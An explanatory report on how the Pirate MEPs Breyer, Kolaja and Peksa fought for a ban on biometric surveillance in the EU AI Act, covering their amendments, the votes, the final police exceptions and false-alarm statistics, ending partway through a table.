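# The Pirate Party MEPs Breyer, Kolaja and Peksa on the AI Act and surveillance

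## The Pirate members and how they worked in the European Parliament

Patrick Breyer of Germany and Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa of Czechia sat in the European Parliament for Pirate parties from July 2019 to July 2024. During those years the European Union wrote its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a general law on how companies and public bodies may build and use AI. The three wanted the Act to ban biometric surveillance of public places, such as face recognition on street cameras, with no exception for the police. The final law contained exceptions, and the Pirates voted against it. Breyer also led a campaign against the automated scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse material, and he continues that campaign outside Parliament.

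The first Pirate party formed in Sweden in 2006 out of disputes over file sharing and copyright. Sister parties in other countries soon also took up privacy, open-source software and government transparency. After the 2019 election, the European Parliament had four Pirate members (MEPs): Breyer, Kolaja, Peksa and Markéta Gregorová of Czechia.

All four joined the Greens/European Free Alliance group (Greens/EFA), which held roughly 70 of the 705 seats while Parliament was working on the AI Act. They were too few to form their own group, which requires at least 23 MEPs from at least a quarter of the member states. The groups share out committee seats, speaking time and negotiating posts, so an MEP without a group has limited access to them. In his foreword to *#PiratesWork in Europe*, the delegation's account of its own record, Breyer called the Pirates "the parliamentary arm of the internet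 community and civil society in Brussels" and said that MEPs from other parties often feel committed to other priorities. This was presumably also true of some of his Greens/EFA colleagues, whose support the Pirates needed for almost everything they did.

### The four members

Breyer is a lawyer. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the storage of telephone and internet traffic data for the German state, became a judge in Schleswig-Holstein in 2004 and sat in that state's parliament from 2012 to 2017. In 2012 and again in 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of the rules on official access to telecoms customers' data after complaints he had helped bring. His case against the logging of visitors to government websites led the EU's Court of Justice to rule in 2016 that even a changing IP address can be personal data. The European Court of Human Rights, however, dismissed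 his complaint against the compulsory registration of prepaid SIM cards. In March 2019, shortly before his election, he sued the European Commission for documents on a research project that was developing a video lie detector for border checks. The project involved emotion recognition, which is AI that infers a person's feelings or intentions from the face, voice or body.

Breyer was a full member of Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which handles policing and data protection. Greens/EFA's *Patrick Breyer* (2024) also lists him as the group's vice-coordinator in the legal affairs committee, a deputy to the MEP who organises the group's work there.

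Kolaja, a software engineer and former product manager at the open-source company Red Hat, came to politics through the campaign against software patents, which he joined in 2003. He sat on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT). According to his official biography, he also sat on the special committee on artificial intelligence, which studied the subject but did not draft legislation. He later joined the inquiry into Pegasus, spyware that takes over phones. He was one of Parliament's fourteen Vice-Presidents until January 2022, and then one of its five Quaestors, who handle administrative and financial matters affecting members. Both offices carry standing in Parliament but no extra vote on legislation.

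Peksa trained as a biophysicist, worked as a researcher and software engineer, and had been a member of the Czech lower house since 2017. In Brussels he sat on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) and on the delegation for relations with the Ukrainian parliament. From November 2019 to June 2024 he chaired the European Pirate Party, the umbrella organisation of the national parties. He took over from Gregorová, whose main committee was international trade.

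Both men worked on other digital laws in their committees. Kolaja was a member of IMCO, which led Parliament's work on the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest online platforms. The Pirates pushed for interoperability, which would let a person on a small messaging service write to someone on WhatsApp without opening an account there. IMCO backed the idea in November 2021. The law as adopted in 2022 requires interoperability of the dominant messaging services but not of social networks. Kolaja also helped start a project to manage the open-source software that European public services share.

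Peksa was a member of ITRE, the committee that led on the regulation creating a European digital identity wallet, a phone app for proving one's identity or age. The Pirates wanted the wallet to be voluntary and opposed a permanent identification number that could link a person's dealings with different services. As in the dispute over cameras, they worried that a convenient system would end up recording where everyone goes and what they do.

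### What a camera at a railway station can do

An ordinary surveillance camera above the entrance to a railway station records the hall, and a person has to watch the footage. Remote biometric identification adds software that recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces, or other bodily traits, with a database. The software finds each face in the picture, converts it into numbers that describe its features, and compares them with those stored for, say, a list of wanted people. If two sets are similar enough, the system reports a match. At a passport gate, by contrast, the traveller steps up knowingly and the software checks the face against a single passport.

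In real-time identification, police run the comparison on live or nearly live footage, so that an officer can stop the traveller before the train leaves. In retrospective identification, which the AI Act calls "post" identification, they make the same comparison on recorded footage. A week after a robbery in the station hall, they might take a still of the robber's face and search a collection of photographs for a name. Much of the later argument was about whether the law should treat the two alike.

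The same camera could instead run behavioural surveillance software, which monitors public places for conduct it classes as abnormal, such as standing near the ticket machines for half an hour, leaving a suitcase unattended or running against the crowd. The software can raise an alarm without identifying anyone, so a ban on identification alone would not cover it, and the Pirates had to ask for a separate ban.

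The Pirates and allied campaigners used the term "biometric mass surveillance" for biometric systems that check everyone in a public place. The AI Act does not define the term. The description is technically fair for a live system, which has to process every passer-by's face to find the one person on its list. The Pirates and their opponents disagreed about whether this amounts to surveillance of everyone else if the system deletes their data within a second.

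### How the AI Act passed, and where four members could act

EU laws like the AI Act need the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, where national governments amend and adopt laws. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose them, and it published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. Before the Commission publishes a proposal, MEPs can do little except write to it. It could easily ignore a letter from four Pirates, so the Pirates looked for signatures from several political groups.

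Parliament then gave the proposal to two committees jointly, IMCO and LIBE. This suited the Pirates, because Kolaja sat on IMCO and Breyer on LIBE, so both could vote on the text in committee. But neither had a central role in the negotiations. Each committee had a rapporteur, the MEP who leads Parliament's work on a file. These were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The other groups each named shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Greens/EFA named Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, neither a Pirate. Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs work out the compromises, and most other committee members see the result shortly before they vote.

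Any MEP can table amendments in committee, and members tabled more than 3,000 on the AI Act. A single amendment rarely survives intact among so many, but it puts exact wording on record. A sympathetic shadow rapporteur can then bring that wording into the compromise talks.

Committees with a secondary interest in a file send the lead committee an opinion, which is a set of proposed changes. The MEP who drafts it sets the starting point for the discussion. Breyer drafted the opinion of the civil liberties committee (LIBE) on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Kolaja later drafted the culture committee's opinion on the AI Act. Opinions are advisory, and the lead committee can reject all of the proposed changes.

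The two lead committees adopted their text in May 2023, and it went to plenary, the sitting of all MEPs. Amendments need more support there than in committee. They must be backed by the lead committee, a political group or one-twentieth of the members, which meant 36 of the 705 MEPs. The four Pirates therefore needed either the support of Greens/EFA or 32 colleagues from anywhere in the chamber. This is one reason they put so much effort into seeking allies in groups they otherwise rarely agreed with. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023.

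The trilogue followed, closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on one text. The governments had settled their position in December 2022, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The rapporteurs speak for Parliament, with the shadow rapporteurs beside them. An MEP outside the negotiations can press his own group's negotiators and tell the public what they are about to concede. A small delegation has the least influence at this stage, which also produced the final wording of the police exceptions.

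The agreed text returned to plenary for the final vote on 13 March 2024, and the Pirates voted against it. At that stage MEPs have close to a yes-or-no choice, because any amendment would break the deal with the governments. Parliament publishes how each MEP voted in a final vote, so the Pirates could still use the list to show voters who had accepted the exceptions. The Council approved the Act in May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

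### After the 2024 election

Breyer did not stand again in June 2024, but he kept campaigning against message scanning from outside Parliament. In a December 2024 post, he criticised the German government for being ready to support the scanning of unencrypted messages on services such as Instagram and Telegram. In another post that month, he argued that Germany could not lawfully introduce a minimum share of the vote for the 2029 European election. Such thresholds matter to small parties. Germany had none in 2019, when the Pirates won Breyer's seat with less than one per cent of the national vote.

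Kolaja and Peksa left Parliament in July 2024, and both have since left the Czech Pirate Party. Kolaja announced his departure after the party's leadership election in November 2024, citing political differences. In 2025 he became policy and advocacy director for Europe at Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had campaigned for a ban on biometric surveillance while he was an MEP. In March 2025 Peksa moved to the Czech branch of Volt, a party that wants a federal Europe.

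Gregorová won re-election and is the only Pirate still in Parliament. Her committee work has moved towards the subjects Breyer and Kolaja used to cover. The European Parliament's profile page, *Markéta GREGOROVÁ*, lists her as a full member of the international trade committee and a substitute on the industry and civil liberties committees. Since September 2024 she has been shadow rapporteur on the CSA Regulation, a permanent law against online child sexual abuse. The Commission proposed it in 2022, and it was still under negotiation in early December 2026.

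She also handled the interim regulation for the group. This temporary EU law lets providers scan messages voluntarily despite the rules on confidential communications. Critics call both measures "chat control". When Parliament voted down an extension in March 2026, she announced in Greens/EFA's *Rejected ChatControl 1.0 extension* that the regulation would end on 3 April without replacement. But the extension came back in July for a second reading, where opponents need a majority of all members (361 of 720), not just of those voting, to block it. Most of the MEPs present opposed the measure, but it passed, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *Budete šmírováni. EU schválila Chat control. Nerudová, Zdechovský, Farský a další*.

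In 2026 she became rapporteur on the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. At a hearing in March, she argued that good cybersecurity rules protect citizens from possible corporate misconduct as well as from outside threats, according to *Cybersecurity Act* (EESC, 2026), a page from the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee. By August her priorities were stronger certification, safer supply chains for critical technology and a larger role for the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026).

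In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the "digital omnibus on AI", a package meant to simplify how the rules take effect. Gregorová became a shadow rapporteur on the proposal in January 2026, a post no Pirate had held when Parliament negotiated the original Act. *Markéta GREGOROVÁ* (2026), a tracker built on Parliament's register of lobby meetings, lists her meetings on the proposal with the French developer Mistral AI, the Czech industry federation and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe.

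## The Pirates' case for banning biometric surveillance without exceptions

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, including a ban on real-time identification in public places that made no exception for the police. The Pirates had been asking for such a ban since before the Commission published its proposal, and this was the closest they came to getting one. Their arguments hardly changed in the two years between the proposal and the vote.

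### Why they wanted no exceptions

Breyer's main argument was that a live search for one person scans everyone. If the police are looking for an abducted child in a busy railway station, the system checks every passing face against the child's. A judge can decide who goes on the watchlist, but everyone else in the station is still scanned, "which is exactly what mass surveillance is", as he put it in *Historic vote* (2023).

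Breyer added, in a speech to Parliament that he published as *Artificial intelligence*, that judges have thousands of people under warrant at any time, so a government allowed to scan for wanted people always has a reason to scan. This step in his argument is weaker, because the Commission's exceptions were limited in time and space, and a two-hour search of one station is not permanent surveillance. Breyer had to assume that the police would obtain one authorisation after another and that the courts would let them, which is plausible given the number of warrants but is still a prediction.

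The Pirates also held that people who feel watched use their freedoms less. Someone who thinks a camera might identify her at a demonstration may stay at home, even if no officer ever looks at the data. From 2021 to 2023 Breyer said repeatedly, in almost the same words, that people who constantly feel watched "cannot freely and courageously stand up for their rights". He cited no study measuring this effect, but in his open letter of October 2021, *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!*, he quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had warned of a "direct negative effect" on freedom of expression and assembly.

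Replying to an earlier letter from Breyer, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2021) agreed that mass surveillance technology risks "a chilling effect on our democratic principles". She wrote that "unconditional" use might discourage people from assembling, and her proposal relied on conditions to prevent this. Those conditions could only work if the people under the cameras knew and trusted them.

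Breyer objected even to a narrow exception because he expected governments to copy it. He wrote that they use exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws. The proposal's design partly supported his concern. A country could use real-time identification only after passing a national law, and the Act would supply a list of acceptable purposes for that law. This would give even governments that had never considered face recognition a start on drafting one.

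In 2021 Breyer had also argued that the Act might itself become a legal basis for surveillance that had been unlawful. Von der Leyen answered that it would complement the data protection rules without weakening them. Existing law was less protective than Breyer suggested, because a separate directive on police use of personal data already let the police process biometric data where this was strictly necessary and national law authorised it. A government could therefore have tried to pass such a law without the AI Act.

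In the debate of 13 June 2023, which the European Parliament published as *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Kolaja asked MEPs whether they would want "the worst politician in your country" to have "a remote control to such spying". When a government loses an election, the next one inherits its cameras, its databases and the laws that authorise them. A judge's approval offers little protection once a government has filled the courts with its friends. Sergey Lagodinsky of Greens/EFA gave the example of Russia, where the police had used face recognition to pick people out in the metro and arrest them for political reasons.

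Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), complained that colleagues used China to silence every legitimate concern about security. This was a fair criticism of some speeches, including Breyer's. But Kolaja's argument does not depend on Europe resembling China today. It is also a reason to put the ban in EU law, since no national government can repeal an EU regulation on its own.

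The Pirates also argued that the technology does not work. Breyer cited false-alarm rates of up to 99% and denied that live biometric surveillance had ever prevented an attack. On its own, this argument would justify only a temporary ban, because better software could remove the objection. Birgit Sippel, a German social democrat, took the more consistent position at an event Breyer moderated while Parliament was still working on its text. She would reject even a system that made no errors, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*.

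### The letter, the resolution and the lawsuit

On 13 April 2021, the press reported on a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal. Two days later, Breyer wrote to von der Leyen and five other commissioners, and 39 colleagues signed with him. Rasmus Andresen, a German Green who signed the letter, published it as *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021).

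The leaked draft would have banned AI systems for the indiscriminate surveillance of "all natural persons". The signatories pointed out that no system can watch all eight billion people, so the ban needed to cover untargeted surveillance of any number of people. They asked the Commission to delete an exemption for authorities acting to safeguard public security, because that is the very reason governments give for mass surveillance. They also wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance in public places and on software that infers a person's gender, sexuality, ethnicity, health or disability.

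Kolaja, Peksa and Gregorová signed, as did many other Greens. So did Svenja Hahn, Nicola Beer and Moritz Körner from the German liberals, Paul Tang and Tiemo Wölken from the social democrats, Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná from the Left, and Tom Vandendriessche from the Flemish far right. No one signed from the EPP, Parliament's largest group. Three signatories later became negotiators on the AI Act: Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak of Greens/EFA, and Hahn for the liberal group, Renew. A second letter followed on 16 April, and the two had 61 different signatories, according to Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021). Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society groups collecting signatures for a ban, listed Breyer and Kolaja among its supporters.

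The letter also claimed that a majority of citizens wanted a ban. In a YouGov survey that the Pirates commissioned in ten EU countries, 55% of respondents rejected biometric mass surveillance in public places, as did 61% of those aged 18 to 34, according to Patrick Breyer's April 2021 press release *Pirates*.

In October 2021 the plenary voted on a report about AI in criminal law. Such a report puts pressure on the Commission but does not change the law. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, was the rapporteur. Breyer was the shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA, and Kolaja was responsible for the opinion of the internal market committee (IMCO). The civil liberties committee (LIBE) had included a call for a ban in the report. Other MEPs tabled amendments to remove it, and Breyer wrote to colleagues on the day of the vote urging them to reject those amendments. Brando Benifei, already one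 of the two rapporteurs for the AI Act, signed the letter.

Parliament kept the call for a ban, asking for an end to police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", as quoted in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. The Pirates consider every live scan mass surveillance, so they could read this as a demand for a complete ban. But an MEP who thought that a targeted search is not mass surveillance could also vote for it. European Business Review reported that Vitanov himself spoke of a "moratorium" on police face recognition.

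In the same resolution, MEPs asked for an end to iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded "video lie detector" project. Its developers were exploring a system in which travellers would make a video call before their journey and software would look for signs of deception. Breyer had sued in 2019 for the project's documents, some of which the European Research Executive Agency, the EU body responsible for the grant, had withheld.

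Breyer won in part on 15 December 2021, when the EU's General Court gave the public access to passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. To protect commercial interests, the court let the agency withhold passages on the iBorderCtrl system itself, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination, according to Breyer. The law firm DeBandt's *Breyer Case* dates the Court of Justice's ruling on his appeal to 7 September 2023, and Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics* reports that the court rejected it. The judges ruled on access to documents, not on whether border guards may use lie detectors. But the outcome is a problem for anyone who relies on testing as a safeguard, since the public may never see the results.

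### The committee amendments of 2022

Breyer and Kolaja put their case into legal wording in committee amendments to the AI Act. Parltrack, a website that compiles parliamentary records, lists ten amendments in *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, eight of which also appear in *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)*. All eight concern recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers explain the purpose of a law. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but the AI Act's binding prohibitions are in Article 5.

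| Recital | Commission's text | Text in the shared amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Real-time identification by the police is "particularly intrusive" and may evoke a feeling of constant surveillance. | It is "particularly corrosive", makes that feeling "justifiable" and gives its users "a position of uncontrollable power". Retrospective identification carries "equally problematic risks". |
| 19 | A ban on police use has three exceptions: searches for victims, threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects of listed serious crimes. | A ban on remote biometric identification has no exceptions. |
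| 33 | Inaccurate systems can discriminate, so real-time and retrospective systems are both high-risk and need logging and human oversight. | Such systems "undermine the essence of fundamental rights", so the law must prohibit them. |

The new recital 19 is a single sentence. It drops "real-time", so the ban would also cover recorded footage, and it no longer singles out the police. Breyer and Kolaja needed a separate argument for recorded footage because their argument about scanning everyone applies less well there. Police can look up one robber from a still image without identifying everyone else in the station hall.

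They answered that retrospective identification would amount to a "surveillance time machine". Live cameras let the police find only people they are already looking for, whereas stored footage lets them choose someone today and trace where she went last year and whom she met. According to the amendment, such searches could reach back "an indeterminate period into the past" as cameras spread and storage grows. How far back they reach depends on how long operators keep their recordings. If a station deletes its footage after three days, the police can go back only three days. Strict deletion rules would therefore meet part of the objection, though they would not help with videos that bystanders post online.

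"Essence" in recital 33 is a legal term. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, lawmakers may restrict a right if the restriction is proportionate, but they must respect its essence. If identification destroys that essence, even a terrorist threat cannot justify an exception. However, the amendment based this conclusion on bias in design and training data, which developers can reduce. The effect on people who feel watched would have been a better basis.

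Breyer's list also contains an amendment to recital 8, on what counts as remote biometric identification. Under his wording, a station could not avoid the rules by posting a warning sign or registering passengers' faces in advance.

### Emotion recognition, exams and public data

Kolaja's other five amendments were for the culture committee's opinion. In one, he proposed banning emotion recognition everywhere except for health and research purposes. His reasons were as much scientific as legal. He argued that the software is based on a fixed link between facial expressions and feelings, and doesn't account for differences between cultures. According to Computer Weekly, the lead committees adopted a narrower ban in May 2023, which covered the police, border management, workplaces and schools. Kolaja's wording would also have stopped shops from analysing their customers' moods.

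Kolaja also wanted to ban e-proctoring of minors, in which software watches students during online exams and flags suspected cheating. He argued that a school has power over its pupils, who can hardly refuse, and that the monitoring violates their privacy and dignity.

The ban did not make it into Parliament's position. In the June 2023 debate, Kolaja told MEPs that the Act would instead classify exam-monitoring technology as high-risk. Schools may use high-risk systems that meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. The new rule was weaker than a ban but covered students in general, not only minors. Kolaja now justified it by saying that "malfunctioning technologies" must not ruin students' careers. Testing and oversight can reduce false accusations of cheating, but his original complaint was that pupils were being observed in their bedrooms, which happens even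 when the software works perfectly.

Peksa had a different interest in AI. When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, he asked for public access to the non-personal data that taxpayers had paid for, so that small companies and researchers could train AI systems with it, a principle he called "public money – public data". On surveillance, he supported Breyer's initiatives by signing the letters of April and October 2021 and the plenary amendment of June 2023.

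### The votes of May and June 2023

IMCO and LIBE voted on their joint text on 11 May 2023. European Pirates' *AI Act* (2023) announced that the committees had voted "to fully ban biometric mass surveillance" by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions. The committees adopted the report as a whole by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, so at least 27 members who supported the report had not voted for the ban.

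The word "fully" was also too strong. The text banned real-time identification but allowed the police to search recorded footage with a judge's prior approval, according to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*. Benifei had earlier called retrospective identification a loophole in the Commission's proposal and promised to do his best for a complete ban. Some of the Pirates' language did get into the committees' text, from which the same article quotes the phrase about "a position of uncontrollable power".

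The committees had not banned behavioural surveillance, and France was planning to use it at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Breyer therefore tried to add a ban in plenary. *Amendment 1* (2023) by Breyer, Daly and colleagues would have banned AI systems for "detecting, monitoring or analysing the behaviour of natural persons or groups thereof" at a distance in publicly accessible spaces. Sixty-two members signed it, well over the 36 required. In their justification, they called such systems "suspicion machines" that report law-abiding people and teach everyone to conform. They also noted that Parliament had asked for a permanent ban on recognising "behavioural signals" in its resolution on AI in criminal law.

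All four Pirates signed the amendment. Other signatories included Clare Daly and Manon Aubry of the Left, Sippel and Wölken of the social democrats, the liberals Karen Melchior and Samira Rafaela, Tiziana Beghin of Italy's Five Star Movement, the Catalan separatist Carles Puigdemont and the German satirist Martin Sonneborn. The two rapporteurs and the Greens' negotiators, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, did not sign. They had agreed the committee compromise with the other groups, and Lagodinsky told the EPP in the debate to respect it, so he could hardly have signed an amendment that sought to change it in the opposite direction.

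The amendment failed on 14 June by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions. It would have passed if fifteen opponents had changed sides. Its wording may have lost it some votes, because software that detects a passenger lying on the tracks also detects behaviour at a distance. The EPP's amendments for police exceptions failed too, so the ban on real-time identification stood.

In the European Pirates' press release *Historic vote* (2023), Breyer called that ban a historic success and acknowledged the defeat on behavioural surveillance. Peksa called an amendment against using cameras to recognise "people's behaviour in public spaces" particularly important. His description matches the ban Parliament had just rejected, but he probably meant the ban on face recognition, because he added "so-called biometric recognition" in brackets.

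Parliament adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, which allowed negotiations with the governments to begin. At the event Breyer moderated, several participants had pledged to reject any deal that did not ban biometric mass surveillance.

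## The case for police exceptions, the final AI Act and the Pirates' vote against it

Parliament's position of June 2023 nearly included an exception for the police. The EPP proposed allowing real-time identification in searches for missing people, including children, but the plenary rejected this by 300 votes to 268, according to The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023). The EPP had fewer than 180 members, so at least 89 MEPs from outside the group voted with it.

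### The case for exceptions

The EPP wanted two further exceptions, for preventing terrorist attacks and for identifying the perpetrators of crimes that carry a sentence of at least three years. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the group, defended the amendments in the debate. According to the European Parliament's transcript, he said that among abducted children who die, 76% do so within three hours. He wanted MEPs to discuss how AI could protect citizens, as well as how to protect citizens from AI.

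Officers looking for an abducted child in a railway station already carry her photograph and look at every face. Software does this faster and can delete everyone else's data within a second. Each passer-by gives up very little, and the search might save the child's life. European police can search homes and tap phones if a judge agrees, and both intrude much further into a person's life than comparing faces does. Anyone who wants an absolute ban has to explain why a judge's approval is enough for a phone tap but not for face recognition.

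But unlike a phone tap, which targets a suspect, a live search scans everyone, and this was the Pirates' main objection. The police can also run an emergency search only if the cameras and software are already in place, so even a rare exception needs permanent equipment. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but not that cameras would find a child whose abductor has driven her away.

National governments had another reason to want exceptions. They answer to voters for public security, and they could not lift an EU ban by themselves after an attack.

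The amendments angered the other groups partly because the EPP had already won a concession. Parliament's text let the police search recorded footage with a court's authorisation, so the new amendments came as a surprise, Agence Europe reported. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) quotes Benifei on the EPP: "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face." The EPP maintained that it had kept the right to table the amendments, according to The European Conservative. MEPs also rejected, by 327 votes to 233, an EPP recital stating that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances.

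### Why the negotiators accepted the deal

The governments did not accept the ban. During the trilogue, Parliament's negotiators considered allowing limited real-time identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The December 2023 deal allowed exceptions for police. It also banned the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build face recognition databases.

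The best argument for accepting this was that rejecting it would not have banned anything. Police use of biometric data would have stayed under the looser existing rules, which had no list of permitted purposes and did not specifically require authorisation for a live search. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal who had signed Breyer's amendment against behavioural surveillance, defended the result on these grounds, writing that the police would need a mandate and could not use the technology indiscriminately.

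The Greens' negotiators also had to weigh the rest of the law. In a statement published by Greens/EFA, Lagodinsky conceded that the protections against face recognition "could have been more robust", but pointed to bans on monitoring the emotions of employees and students, and to mandatory assessments of how some systems affect fundamental rights. Van Sparrentak stressed the new duties for the largest AI models. The Act also lets member states adopt stricter laws on biometrics. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024), who were critical of the deal, called on Germany to use this freedom for a complete ban.

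### What the final law allows

Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans police use of real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
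- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II

Annex II lists sixteen offences, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Since national criminal codes differ, the same conduct may justify a live search in one country but not in another.

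Before the police can run such a search at a railway station, their country must have passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and convince a judge or an independent authority that the search is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The authorisation must limit when and where the police search, and for whom.

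The conditions for retrospective identification are in Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces. They are weaker in almost every respect.

| | Real-time identification | Retrospective identification |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Annex II offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | In advance, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Requested in advance or within 48 hours |
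| No authorisation needed | Never | For the first identification of a possible suspect, based on facts directly linked to the offence |
| New national law | Required | Not required by the Act, though existing data protection law still applies |

The exemption for a first identification matters most. Under the Act, the police can try to identify the robber in the station hall without asking a judge. Such a search can lead to the arrest of the wrong person. In the United States, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Hers is one of at least nine documented wrongful arrests reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The AI Act forbids decisions that harm a person legally if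 they rest solely on a match, but a careless officer can treat weak evidence as confirmation of the match.

Parliament's 2023 text had allowed retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with judicial authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for the liberals, complained that the December agreement had not included the weaker rules, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

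### The vote of 13 March 2024

Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) list Breyer, Kolaja, Peksa and Gregorová among those against. Two French members of Greens/EFA, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, also voted against. The group voted 58 to 6 in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

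Many of the Pirates' former allies voted for the Act, including Birgit Sippel, who had said she would reject even error-free face recognition, and Paul Tang and Tiemo Wölken, who had signed the letter of April 2021. Hahn and Moritz Körner, two liberals who had also signed it, abstained. Only the Left voted mostly against the Act, with 21 of its 29 voting members opposed. The majority was so large that the Pirates could oppose the Act without risking the parts they liked.

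Kolaja liked several of them. In the Pirates' statement on the day of the vote, published by Patrick Breyer, he welcomed the rules on e-proctoring that he had negotiated. In European Pirates' *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act* (2024), from a month earlier, when the lead committees approved the deal, he had also praised the ban on social scoring. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result. The Commission had already proposed banning public authorities from doing this.

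But Kolaja concluded that the negatives outweighed the positives. He said the governments had created a legal framework for "widespread snooping on people by biometric cameras", and that the Act "explicitly legalises" a tool it should have banned. His claim about legalisation needs qualifying, because governments that want the power must still win a vote at home.

Breyer went further, saying that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "ending up legitimising it". He named several technologies that, in his view, the Act would allow governments to use.

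### Breyer's claims and the text

Breyer said, correctly, that the police could use face recognition on CCTV recordings "even for petty offences". Article 26(10) covers any criminal offence and sets no minimum sentence. His *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* gives the examples of homeless people accused of trespassing in Como and of graffiti sprayers. These cases are covered only if national law treats the conduct as a crime. Each search must also be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, so a court might still find a search for a graffiti sprayer excessive.

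His warning of "ubiquitous real-time face surveillance" overstates what the Act permits. He based it on his earlier argument about outstanding warrants, to which he had added an unsourced figure of more than 6,000 people wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences. Even if the number is right, a warrant does not show that the suspect will pass through a particular station, and the judge must limit the time and area to what is strictly necessary. But Article 5 sets no maximum duration and does not rule out repeated authorisations.

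The claim about "racial classification" holds in part. Article 5 bans systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A recital reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company, gives the harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The police exemption does not mention race, but its wording is loose enough that a police force could argue it allows sorting images by skin colour or apparent ethnicity.

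Breyer was right about AI "video lie detectors". The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The final law dropped Parliament's wider ban and classes police and border lie detectors as high-risk, so governments may use them if the systems meet the requirements. Behavioural surveillance, which Breyer also listed, is not among the prohibited practices either.

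### How often the software is wrong

The Pirates' best-known figure on accuracy is an error rate of "up to 99%". It appeared without a source in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* in October 2021. Breyer repeated it in 2022 in *EU governments open the door for biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, again without a source, and specified that he meant false positives. The figure may come from early British trials. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that 102 of 104 alerts from the London police's system, or 98%, had been wrong.

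In his June 2023 speech, Breyer said that "up to 99% of citizens have been falsely reported as suspects". The figure only makes sense as the share of alarms that are false. Taken literally, it would mean that the system raised an alarm for almost everyone who walked past.

The two can differ widely. Researchers at the University of Essex examined six live trials in London and found that 81% of the people flagged were false matches, while the police put the error rate at about one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*. The researchers divided the false alarms by the total number of alarms. The police method gives a much lower rate because it counts everyone scanned.

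Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station and 10 of them are wanted. The software finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100 people. About 93% of the 108 alarms are therefore false. The table shows the same calculation with error rates from two real deployments.

| Share of innocent people flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
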